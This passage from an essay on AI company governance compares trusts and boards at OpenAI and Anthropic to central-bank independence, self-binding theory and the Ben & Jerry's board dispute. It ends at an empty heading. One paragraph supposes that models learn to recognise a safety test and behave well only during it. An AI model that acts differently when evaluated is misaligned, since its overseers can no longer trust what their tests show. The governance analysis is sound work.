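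Another reply accepts that guardians are as easy to overturn as promises. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, imagined a government that promises to pay a firm for a project but would rather not pay once the firm has finished. The government can write its promise into law at a cost, and must pay the same cost again to break it. Perino assumed that protecting a delegated decision costs the same. If the right payment is known from the start, McCallum is correct and delegation gains nothing. But if the project might turn out to be worth less than expected, an official who can see its value will sometimes pay less than the law allows. This makes strong commitments less wasteful, so the government is willing to make a stronger one. Similarly, founders who don't know how cautious they will need to be in three years might accept a strict guardian when they would refuse a strict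 rule.

McCallum himself defended the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010). He argued that easy money raises output and employment within two or three months but takes a year or two to raise inflation. An impatient decision-maker will therefore choose too much of it. A rushed AI launch can have similar timing, with revenue in the first week and any harm much later.

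### Agents and trustees

How easily an owner can take back a decision depends partly on what the guardian received. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished an agent, who carries out someone else's instructions, from a trustee, to whom that person has transferred the power itself. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, quote his summary: "Trustees are agents, but not all agents are trustees". They measure a guardian's freedom as the powers it has received minus the means others have of controlling it.

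The same body can be a trustee in one role and an agent in another. When the European Commission enforces the European Union's competition rules, it acts as a trustee, because its power comes from a treaty. The courts can reverse its decisions, but governments that dislike them would have to revise the treaty. When the Commission applies ordinary EU legislation, it is closer to an agent, because the legislators who wrote the law can rewrite it.

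Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argued that governments hand decisions to independent bodies mainly to make their commitments believable. The need for experts is a more common explanation, but he pointed out that governments can hire experts without giving up any power. One of his examples is American utilities, which cities regulated throughout the nineteenth century. A water company can't move its pipes once they are laid, so the city is then tempted to force its prices down, and companies that expect this won't invest. Nearly thirty states set up their own utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to protect investors from the cities.

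To make a commitment credible, people need to choose an agent whose preferences differ from their own. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, notes that this means breaking the ally principle, as Rogoff's owner does. The ally principle is political scientists' name for the usual advice to pick an agent who shares your preferences. A board of trustees filled with the founders' close friends and admirers may give sensible advice, but it won't restrain the founders much.

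A trustee also needs some reason to do the job well. Rasmusen (1998), in *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*, argues that judges and central bankers often care more about pride, policy, place and power than about money. Such motives can make a trustee hard to bribe without making the trustee competent. Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005), in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, treat the risk of being stuck with an incompetent official as the main drawback of a long, secure term. Rules that stop an owner from removing a guardian for being strict will often also protect a guardian who is bad at the job.

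In an AI company, a guardian's powers matter more than its title. If the founders can replace the trustees whenever they like, the trustees are agents in Majone's sense, even if a legal document calls the arrangement a trust.

### What happened to central banks

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries, using inflation figures from 1955 to 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little evidence that political control affected real interest rates or the level or variability of growth and unemployment. Lower inflation seemed to come without harm to growth or employment, although Rogoff's model predicts that a strict central banker will let employment vary more. One possible explanation is McCallum's other objection in 1995, that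 a central bank can avoid the temptation to inflate and still respond fully to shocks.

Sixteen countries are a small sample, and central bank independence was not assigned to them at random. Adam Posen suggested that independence works only where a coalition in society is committed to protecting it, and that the financial community is the most important part of that coalition. On this view, a country with powerful opponents of inflation might have both an independent central bank and low inflation, even if the bank's independence did little to lower inflation. Alesina disputed Posen's evidence.

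Independence is also hard to measure. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco described an analysis of 24 countries that found no correlation between central banks' independence in law and in practice. The Bank of Japan was legally subordinate to the Ministry of Finance, so one index ranked it below the Bank of Italy. Alesina and Summers rated the Bank of Japan slightly above average because of how it had behaved for twenty years.

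Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies to see whether the link held despite these difficulties. They found significant publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. After allowing for it, they still found a genuine effect on inflation. An earlier version of the paper reports that the results for rich countries vary with the measure of independence and the years studied, so the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of the effect's size.

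It is less clear which part of independence matters. The Congressional Research Service's review *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* distinguishes a board isolated from politics, the power to refuse to finance government deficits, and a mandate that puts stable prices first. In industrial countries, measures of independence based on the last two were associated with low and stable inflation. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a 2017 Reserve Bank of Australia speech, Guy Debelle recalled a related conclusion he reached with Stanley Fischer in the 1990s, that central banks did best when someone else set their goal and they were free to choose how to reach it. An AI company that appoints independent trustees but gives them no clear goal and no power to refuse has left out the features associated with low inflation at central banks.

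A recent dispute at the Federal Reserve tested how far the law protects a guardian. A president may remove a Fed governor only for cause. In August 2025, President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. No president had removed a Fed official since Congress created the central bank in 1913, according to the South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed her to stay in her job while she fights the dismissal. The court voted 5–4, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook* (2026), because Trump had not given her the protections she was entitled to. The ruling left open whether he could remove her by following the right procedure.

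Other guardians lost their protection from dismissal the same day. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and let presidents fire the heads of independent agencies other than the Fed at will. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom Trump had fired without giving a cause although federal law required one. The justices had already let him keep her out of office while her case continued. Persson and Tabellini's argument requires a lawsuit to delay removal, as Cook's does but Slaughter's did not. A company's trustees would also need that delay if the founders tried to dismiss them in breach of the rules, since winning in court a year after the launch would be of little use.

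### Why an AI company's guardian has a harder job

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, now sits on Anthropic's trust, but a trustee's job is harder than a central banker's. Government statisticians publish an inflation figure every month that anyone can compare with the central bank's target, but no such figure shows whether an AI company is being careful enough. Founders therefore can't use Walsh's penalty or Svensson's target, and are left with Rogoff's original solution of choosing people whose priorities differ from their own. Outsiders then have to work out what those priorities are. Rogoff suggested looking at a candidate's career, friends and past statements, which is reasonable evidence but much weaker than a record of results.

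People also disagree about what success would look like. If a central bank raises interest rates and inflation falls, it can point to the result. If trustees delay a launch and no disaster follows, nobody knows whether the delay prevented one or was unnecessary. Trustees who approve everything may have an equally clean record for years. A guardian can't easily build the kind of reputation that Rotondi relied on if outsiders can't tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

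Guardians may also not understand the technology well enough to respond to surprises. Rogoff remarked in 1986 that economists knew far more about handling oil shocks than they had in 1960, because they had lived through some. AI trustees may face a new kind of problem with each generation of models. In the inflation model, the guardian sees the shock clearly but reacts less than the owner would like. But trustees who can't tell whether a worrying test result is serious have to choose between blocking the launch and trusting the engineers who want to go ahead.

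The trustees often depend on the company to learn that there was a worrying result. Rogoff warned that a complicated rule is hard to enforce when only the government finds it worthwhile to follow all the relevant information. The Federal Reserve has its own economists and works largely from figures that outsiders can check. An AI company runs many of its own tests on models that nobody outside has used, and its managers can decide what to tell the trustees and when. The managers may not need to dismiss or overrule the trustees. If they describe a serious fault as a minor one, even trustees with ideal priorities and complete job security will approve the launch.

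## Do the founders bind themselves or other people?

In Rogoff's model, the owner who hands over a decision also lives with the result. An AI company has founders, investors, staff and, in time, successors. A guardian may take power from some of them and leave the rest as free as before. The founders bind themselves if the guardian takes power from them. If it takes power from the investors instead, the founders may end up freer, because the guardian keeps the investors from interfering.

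### What the founders and their lawyers said

Clark (2018), who later co-founded Anthropic, presented OpenAI's recently published charter to a House committee. According to TIME, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the charter. In it, OpenAI expects to need a great deal of money and promises to minimise conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders". The promise covered the founders who worked there, because they were employees, as well as their backers.

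When OpenAI (2019) created its for-profit arm, it turned the promise into rules. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the new company at a time. On questions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts, only directors without a stake could vote. Two founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were on that board when they wrote the announcement, and they said OpenAI was committed to its mission "legally and personally".

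Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023. Asked whether the world should trust him, he replied that it shouldn't, because no one person deserves that much trust, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He said he had no shares with extra votes and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

At the same event, Altman said that he owned no equity and already had enough money. But Robison (2023) also reported his admission that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job. He wanted more impact and a more interesting life. The 2019 voting rule does not address that temptation because it excludes only directors with a financial stake, but a board that can dismiss the chief executive can address it.

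This is the clearest statement by a founder about himself, but Altman did not say that he expected to abandon his own plans later. He said that nobody should hold so much power unchecked, and a person who is sure of his own steadiness could agree with that.

Earlier that month, Altman had instead talked about investors, saying that a company developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). Here he distrusts the investors' judgement and wants room to use his own.

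Morley and colleagues, who are lawyers for Anthropic, were explaining why the stockholder majority required to override the trustees increases over time when they wrote of an "increasing need for commitment" as the company's technology grows more powerful. The phrase sounds like a founder's fear of temptation, but the rule restrains the founders only to the extent that they own stock, and the lawyers did not suggest that the founders would become less trustworthy. Brian Israel's wish that Anthropic should not "be railroaded" into a launch could be about the founders or other people, because he didn't say who might do the railroading.

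### What the founders did

The founders' actions support the self-binding reading better than their words. Strotz advised making decisions well before they take effect, and both companies acted early. When OpenAI wrote its 2019 rules, the for-profit arm had about 100 employees and planned to develop technology rather than commercial products. Only three of the nonprofit's eight directors worked there. Four years later, according to Robison, the company was worth $27 billion.

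Venture capitalists usually tell founders to experiment with the product, not the company's structure. Anthropic's founders decided to ignore this advice when they started the company in 2021, TIME reported, and they set up the trust in 2023. At first the trustees elected one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July 2024 and three that November, in line with fundraising milestones. People who expected money to tempt them might well write a schedule like this, which gives the trustees more power as the company raises more money.

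The arrangements also reduce the founders' own power. Altman could have asked for the extra votes that technology founders commonly get. Anthropic's founders let people with no equity in the company choose most of the board, which can replace the chief executive. A founder who only wanted to look responsible could have published a statement of values without giving up any votes.

### Elster's change of mind

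The case against this reading comes mainly from Jon Elster, who wrote two books about Ulysses and rejected part of the first in the second. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he set out conditions for self-binding, which Rothwell (2025) examines one by one in *Ulysses Rebound*. A person must act now to make a later decision more likely. The act must start a process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It must also take less willpower than resisting the temptation later would.

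A smoker who stops buying cigarettes so that he won't have any later meets the first condition, but one who forgets her cigarettes at home does not, even though she can't smoke either. The definition therefore depends on motive, and if two founders sign identical documents, perhaps only one is binding himself.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that handing your car keys to a friend starts a causal process in the outside world, in Elster's sense, because you don't control the friend's decision about whether to return them. Rothwell replies that giving up control is the point. Her reply fits guardians well, since founders would have no use for a trustee whose every decision they controlled.

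Elster also applied the idea to whole societies. He suggested that voters use periodic elections to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness, since policy would keep switching from one plan to another if they could recall politicians at any moment. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he called this a mistake and wrote that obviously no electorate had ever done such a thing. In *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish translation of an article on the same theme, he adds that politicians' motives probably explain why voters lose the power of recall.

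Elster credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with part of the change in his view. Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. One of his examples is the French constitution of 1791. Louis XVI had threatened the constituent assembly by massing troops around Versailles, where it met. The assembly, without the king's participation, then wrote a rule that he could not bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature agreed.

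A majority can treat its successors the same way. Suppose 51% of an assembly favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon. They can vote now to require a 67% majority for any change. This restrains the current minority and future voters, but the current majority gives up nothing it wanted to do.

Elster also came to doubt that a society has a self to bind. A person who wants both to quit smoking and to have a cigarette is divided, but one part of him plans ahead and can restrain the rest. In a society, no group has a better claim than the others to speak for the general interest. Elster wrote that society has "neither an ego nor an id". The political theorist Stephen Holmes found a related flaw in the comparison. He wrote in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* that Ulysses was already a coherent decision-maker with an obedient crew before he ordered anyone to tie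 him up.

Elster's other objection was that a constitution might not bind anybody, because nothing outside a society can enforce it, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. This applies much less to companies, because courts and attorneys general are outside a company and can hold it to its documents if somebody has the right to ask them. His point about binding other people is a bigger problem for the self-binding reading.

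Elster still accepted some cases as genuine self-binding. In 1989–90, Hungary's constituent assembly created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's laws. Romania's assembly, by contrast, made it possible in 1991 to overturn such a court's decisions. In 1992, Czech legislators kept the government from running the central bank. Elster allowed that such a rule can be self-binding if the government comes from the majority that votes for it.

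### Whose power shrinks?

On the view Elster reached, AI company founders may resemble the French assembly more than Ulysses. They expect investors to press for profit and successors to care less about the mission, so they write rules to restrain both. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2009) asks whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves or bind others to increase their own freedom of action. In his remark about public investors, Altman describes binding others for that purpose.

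OpenAI's founders worried from the start about other people developing AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that they expected the public to suffer if a company with a profit motive developed it. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, describes a 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that Google should not be the company to do it. But their remedy also restrained them, because OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation barred any of the organization's income or assets from benefiting a director or other private person.

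If founders fear themselves, their power should shrink as temptation grows, while they are still running the company. If they fear other people, investors and successors should lose power while the founders keep theirs. Some provisions at the two companies suggest that founders fear themselves, and others suggest that they fear other people.

| Provision | Who loses power | Effect on the founders |
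|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board can dismiss the chief executive | The chief executive | Altman could lose his job |
| Only OpenAI directors without a stake vote on conflicts (2019) | Directors with a stake | A founder with a stake loses a vote, and one without a stake does not |
| Anthropic's trustees elect more directors over time (2023) | Other stockholders | Depends on how many votes the founders would otherwise have |
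| Overriding Anthropic's trustees takes a growing majority (2023) | Stockholders who want an override | Founders also find an override harder to arrange |
| Anthropic's directors serve staggered three-year terms once most founders have left (2026) | Later stockholders | None on founders who have left |

The third row matters most because the schedule linked to fundraising was such good evidence for self-binding. Suppose a board has five seats, each filled by a simple majority of votes. Founders with 60% of the votes can choose all five directors, so they lose control of the board if a trust takes three seats. Founders with only 30% have no control to lose, since the investors can choose all five. A trust that takes three seats protects these founders from the investors, especially if the trustees share the founders' views.

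Founders usually start by binding mainly themselves, but increasingly bind other people as they sell shares to raise money. A trust that gains board seats as the company raises money may therefore gain control at about the time when investors otherwise would. Setting up the trust early doesn't show whom the founders mean to bind, because founders who fear temptation should act before it arrives, and those who want to restrain investors should act while they can still set the terms on which investors buy.

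However, Anthropic had a simpler way to keep investors from gaining control. Israel told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google, which had together invested about $6 billion, held no voting shares. If the founders had cared only about restraining investors, they could have sold them all non-voting stock and kept the board for themselves. But they also gave board seats to a trust, which suggests a further purpose. They may have wanted to restrain themselves, or whoever runs Anthropic after them, since a trust can outlast its founders.

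Anthropic's 2026 listing is further evidence that the founders are binding other people. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the company's filing as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the founders keep a narrow majority of the vote on most matters outside the trust's control. People who feared their own judgement would be unlikely to describe themselves this way. Protection against investors will also increase once most of the founders have left and can no longer provide it. The board will then divide into three groups, so stockholders will be able to replace only about a third of their directors at each annual election.

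The provisions fit a mixture of motives better than either reading alone. Most of the restrictions fall on investors and successors, but a chief executive whose board can dismiss him has also accepted a real constraint. By Elster's standard, this arrangement could count as self-binding if the founders accepted it in order to bind themselves.

### Founders who bind one another

Seip's contrast between binding oneself and binding others is less sharp in a small group. Each of Anthropic's seven founders might feel sure of themselves but less sure of the other six. If all seven accept a rule for that reason, each is also bound by it. The law also helps, because a court can enforce a promise between two people, though it would ignore a private vow.

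Suppose that each founder, deciding alone, would give in to a tempting launch one time in five, and that the launch needs four votes out of seven. If their lapses are independent, four or more founders will give in together only about one time in thirty. But their lapses are rarely independent, because a rival's announcement or a shortage of cash puts pressure on all of them in the same week. If they always give in together, the chance that the launch is approved is still one in five. They could then release one another from the promise, as Rogoff's unanimous legislature could overrule its central bank. Co-founders can guard well against one person's bad judgement, but they need an outsider to guard against a temptation they all share.

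Another reply to Elster treats the company as the self. On this view, the early managers who make a rule and the later managers who want to break it are stages in the life of one agent. Holmes, whom Rothwell quotes, compared constitutions to rules of grammar, which make conversation possible. A company's founding documents do something similar by settling whose votes count as the company's decision. They also state a purpose, which gives long-term planning a better claim to represent the company than any faction has to represent society in Elster's account.

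The founders wrote the company's purpose, so treating it as the company's true self gives their first opinion a permanent advantage over everything later managers learn. Waldron objected to a similar argument in politics, where defenders of old constitutions say that a single people, existing across centuries, bound itself. He thought this strained any ordinary idea of a self. *Constitutional precommitment* (2009) adds that a community counts as governing itself only if it does not systematically discriminate against some of its members. If it does, it splits into two groups, one of which rules the other.

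Investors and employees are in a better position than citizens, because they choose to join. OpenAI had all of them sign an agreement that the charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake, and printed the warning in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork. Their consent makes the restriction fairer, but it is still a rule that founders wrote for investors rather than for themselves.

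The company-as-agent reply may still be right about successors. Someone who takes over Anthropic in ten years will hold the founders' jobs, face their temptations and perhaps use their arguments. It matters little to people outside the company whether Amodei or his successor launches an unsafe model. But a founder who restrains a successor hasn't shown that he doubts himself, and that self-doubt was the reason for comparing the structures to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast.

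A structure can also bind both the founders and other people, whatever the founders intended. Elster distinguishes what a rule does from why people adopted it. For example, some countries require two successive parliaments to approve a constitutional amendment. He is certain that nobody adopted this requirement to overcome time inconsistency, but it can have that effect, because a passing impulse may not last until the next parliament. Similarly, founders might make directors independent to protect the company from investors and later find that those directors can stop the founders too.

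Motive still affects how founders treat the rule later. Founders who want protection from themselves have a reason to repair a weak rule, at least while they are calm, whereas those who set out to restrain others will defend the rule until it restricts them and then look for a way around it.

### Why the words don't settle it

A founder who fears himself can say that the board can fire him because he values the restraint, but a founder who wants control can say the same thing to reassure people who might otherwise restrain him more. Altman made his remark at an event where he also called for outside audits and safety tests of the most powerful models, and rejected the charge that OpenAI wanted regulation to protect its lead. The audience couldn't tell from the remark alone which kind of founder he was.

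A founder who privately doubts his own resolve has good reason to talk about investors, since few staff or customers want to hear that the chief executive expects to give in. A founder who talks about pressure from shareholders may therefore be afraid of what he would do himself. In a 2017 interview that Latsonas quotes, Altman said of OpenAI, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". He could have meant that shareholders would force such decisions on him, or that he would come to want them himself.

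Whether a founder is grateful afterwards might be better evidence of whether he meant to bind himself. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens its chapter on constitutions with a passage from Spinoza, who says that Ulysses thanked his comrades for disobeying him. Altman, by contrast, was still angry with the directors who briefly dismissed him in November 2023 when he discussed it more than a year later, Quartz reported. But his anger doesn't show that he never wanted a board with that power. A founder can sincerely want directors to be able to dismiss him and still believe that they did it for a bad reason. Ulysses had less cause for such a complaint, because his crew followed the exact instructions he had given them beforehand.

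Later changes to a structure are just as hard to interpret. Latsonas compares OpenAI to Ben, an imaginary vegan who lectures his friends for years about the harm meat does, then orders a steak and says he has reconsidered. Altman explained in 2019 that OpenAI had failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and in May 2025 he told employees that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He may have learned that the original structure could not pay for the research, he may have given in to the temptation the founders had feared, or he may never have regarded the structure as a restraint on himself. His explanation doesn't settle the question, because a founder who has given in will offer much the same explanation as one who has learned something, and both may believe it.

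## The case for leaving a way out

A founder who has learned that an old rule is wrong ought to be able to change it, even if outsiders can't tell him from a founder who has given in. Suppose an AI company binds itself to run a particular safety test before every launch, and a few years later its models can recognise the test and behave well during it. If nobody can change the rule, the company will have to keep running a test that no longer detects anything. Guardians may also mistakenly block a model that would have done a lot of good, and if nobody can remove them, nobody can correct the mistake while they remain in charge.

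### How much freedom to keep

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied how people should save when they expect both to be tempted to spend and to learn something useful later. Someone who expected only temptation should remove every later choice, while someone who expected only new information should keep them all. A company faces the same problem when it divides its computing power between products, which bring in money now, and safety research, whose benefits come later.

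Let x be the share that goes to products and θ the urgency of the company's need for revenue. Looking ahead calmly, the founders want to maximise

θ ln x + ln(1 − x)

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of computing power does less good than the one before. When the quarter arrives, present bias reduces the weight on safety research to β, so the founders maximise

θ ln x + β ln(1 − x)

Let β = 0.6, as before. In an ordinary quarter, with θ = 1, the calm founders would give products 50% and the tempted founders would give them 62.5%. In a financial crisis, with θ = 3, the figures are 75% and 83%.

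If an outsider could verify a crisis, the founders could write a rule that allowed 75% in a crisis and 50% otherwise. Amador and colleagues point out that there would then be no trade-off between commitment and flexibility. The trade-off exists because only the person who is tempted knows how great the need is.

The founders can still do well here by allowing themselves only two choices, 50% or 75%. In an ordinary quarter they would like 62.5%, but the rule excludes it, and they slightly prefer 50% to 75% (−1.109 versus −1.119 on the formula above). In a crisis they choose 75%. Both choices match what they wanted when they were calm. But if β were 0.5, they would choose 75% every time, and the rule would fail.

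Need is harder to separate from temptation when it can take any value in a range. Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always includes a minimum, which here would be a minimum share for safety research. Under certain conditions on how likely each level of need is, the best rule lets people choose anything above that minimum. If no crisis is worse than θ = 3, 80% for products is always too much, so refusing founders who ask for it loses no useful flexibility.

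The 2006 paper also concluded that, with only two levels of need, the best arrangement never imposes a penalty that benefits nobody. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected this, showing that the best arrangement can include such a penalty. A penalty can discourage people from using an exception without ruling it out, so they use it only when they need it badly.

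### A way out at a price

Susanne Lohmann applied this idea to central banks in 1992. She started from Rogoff's strict central banker and showed that the government does better if it can overrule the banker by accepting a fixed penalty. Debelle and Fischer write in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that the central bank then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

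Suppose a company's founders lose 5 units of value whenever they overrule their trustees. In an emergency where overruling them is worth 12, the founders do it and come out 7 ahead. When a minor problem makes it worth only 2, they leave the trustees alone. The arrangement works well in both cases, but the founders will also overrule the trustees for a tempting launch that feels worth 8.

Raising the penalty for an override to 9 would stop the launch and still let the founders deal with the emergency. But the temptation may grow with the company. If a launch feels worth 15 once a rival is close behind, the penalty has to exceed 15, which would also deter the founders from overriding in an emergency worth 12. As the penalty rises with the temptation, it prevents the founders from responding to more real emergencies. Once temptations are larger than emergencies, no penalty can prevent tempting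 launches without also blocking emergency responses, so somebody has to examine the founders' reasons.

An override also affects guardians who are never overruled. In the inflation example from the section on guardians, the owner of the decision gives output a weight of 1 and the guardian gives it a weight of 0.25. People expect inflation of 0.5. Suppose that an override costs the owner 1. In normal times the owner would gain only 0.56 by overruling the guardian, so the guardian is safe. Then a shock lowers output by 2. The guardian would like inflation of 0.9 and the owner would like 2.25. If the guardian insisted on 0.9, the owner would gain 1.82 from an override and would use it. The guardian therefore sets inflation at 1.25, where an override would gain the owner exactly 1 and is no longer worth the cost. (In the full model people would foresee some of this and expect slightly higher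 inflation.)

The owner gets a better response to the shock without overruling anybody. But trustees would also give way to a strong temptation, for the same reason. If founders have never overruled their trustees, the trustees may have been free to do as they thought best, or they may have backed down each time.

An exit with a badly set penalty can be worse than no exit. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise to keep their exchange rate fixed but can change it in a crisis if they accept a political penalty. The inflation table in the section on sincere promises gives a simple version of his result. A government that promises zero inflation gains 1 by breaking the promise if people believed it, and 4 if people expected inflation of 2. Suppose the penalty for breaking it is 2. The government then keeps the promise if people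 trust it but breaks it if they doubt it, which proves the doubters right. When people doubt the promise, the country's loss is 4, compared with 2 if there had been no exit.

Something similar could happen at an AI company. If people expect the founders to overrule their trustees before the next launch, cautious researchers may leave and rivals may speed up. The founders then lose more by waiting, so an override they would otherwise have rejected starts to look worthwhile.

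Obstfeld also argued that the cost has to fall on the person who decides. In his example, a policymaker loses part of their salary to the government's budget, so society loses nothing. By the same reasoning, founders who overrule their trustees should lose something of their own, such as shares. If the company paid a fine instead, some of the money might come out of its safety research.

### Guardians who do too much

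Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much to protect a company's mission. They accept that guardians can also do too little, which is the usual worry. Investors have the money the company needs, founders have influence, and employees who own shares want the price to rise, so guardians may gradually put profit ahead of the mission.

Fried and Reiter describe guardians as "agents without principals". An agent normally acts for someone who can reward good work and dismiss the agent for bad work. Investors, for example, can pay a chief executive in shares and replace one who loses money. But guardians choose their own successors, and nobody can measure how much they have benefited humanity, so their pay can't be tied to it. Using an ice cream company as their main example, Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may harm both investors and their own mission, a combination they call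 "double trouble".

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to close the deal. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. They were responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would harm the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

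For two decades, Unilever and the independent directors kept their disagreements private. According to the directors, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever dropped the plan after they objected.

The public break came over Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. Activists had been pressing the board since about 2014 to stop sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021 the company announced, at the independent directors' insistence and over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law did not allow a company to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.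 The independent directors told NBC that this was not their position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value, but it had also reported disappointing results that month, so the boycott can't explain the whole fall. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. His licence had been about to end, and now he could sell the ice cream there for as long as he liked, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. The directors sued Unilever the following month and settled in December, when Unilever agreed, among other things, to pay $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups.

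Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back. They favor the kill switch as a remedy because guardians who know that stockholders can remove them should avoid unreasonable decisions. They also doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that if investors strongly object to a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off". Lohmann's central banker behaves the same way. However, Fried acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the switch at Anthropic.

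The evidence for this comes from three companies, the only ones Fried and Reiter could find with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests. Two of them had a crisis, one after twenty years without open conflict. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always cause harm. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

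Ben & Jerry's is good evidence that guardians can be expensive for investors, but weaker evidence that guardians with too much power defeat their own mission. The directors failed to stop sales because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without their consent. With complete control of it, they might have cost investors even more, but they would probably have stopped sales. Part of the trouble was that the 2000 agreement divided power between the directors and Unilever, who disagreed about which decisions each controlled.

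The directors were also less secure than they looked. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

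Central banks provide a larger sample. Debelle and Fischer found that, since 1962, industrial countries with more independent central banks had on average lost more output in recessions. Germany's highly independent central bank generally gave up more output for each point of inflation it removed than the Federal Reserve did. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent and has to answer for what it does. Their evidence supports Fried and Reiter's general point that guardians can do too much, but it doesn't show that investors are the right people to stop them.

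### Who should hold the release?

A release protects nobody if the people who hold it profit from giving in, as investors do when a launch is risky and lucrative. Fried and Reiter may be right that investors would hold back if they knew humanity was in danger, but investors would usually have to decide while the danger was still in dispute, with a chief executive telling them the guardians were overreacting. They could remove the guardians in good faith and still be wrong. Fried and Reiter themselves say a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

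Other people could hold the release instead, and each group has its own weakness.

| Holder | Why they might use it well | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | They pay for the guardians' mistakes | They profit when the company gives in |
| Founders | They know the company and its technology best | They are the people who wanted to be bound |
| Staff | They see problems early | Many own shares, and they may be loyal to the founders |
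| Courts | They gain nothing from a launch | They are slow and know little about AI |
| Public officials | They act for the public, which bears the risk | They are short of staff and open to political pressure |

Staff may be able to release a company from its binding commitments even if no document gives them that power. In 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned, and the board gave in. Any company whose value depends on a few hundred researchers is open to similar pressure. Founders who want guardians to withstand it have to think about how they pay their staff as well as who votes for directors.

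Courts are better at deciding whether somebody broke a rule than whether a model is safe. In Delaware, for example, if the directors of a public benefit corporation are informed and have no personal conflict of interest, a court will uphold how they balance profit and mission unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. A court applying that test would rarely stop a guardian who was merely too cautious or a director who was too keen to launch. It could do more if the founding documents defined exactly what counts as an emergency.

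Fried and Reiter suspect that the state attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit may lack the will, means or political influence to step in effectively. These officials are also least likely to have time when several companies are launching at once.

Requiring two groups to agree helps only if different things tempt them, which rules out pairing founders with investors. Investors and a court would be a better pair. Investors would have a reason to complain about wasteful guardians, and the court could refuse to agree if their only complaint was that the guardians had cost them money.

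The effect of the release also matters. A kill switch that ends the guardians' power gives investors control of the company, so they have a reason to use it even against good guardians. If investors could instead dismiss a guardian but an independent body chose the replacement, they could still remove someone incompetent or reckless, and they would gain much less by removing someone for being careful. This would not help if every careful successor made the same mistake, but then the fault would probably lie in the mission or the rules.

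### Which self should other people obey?

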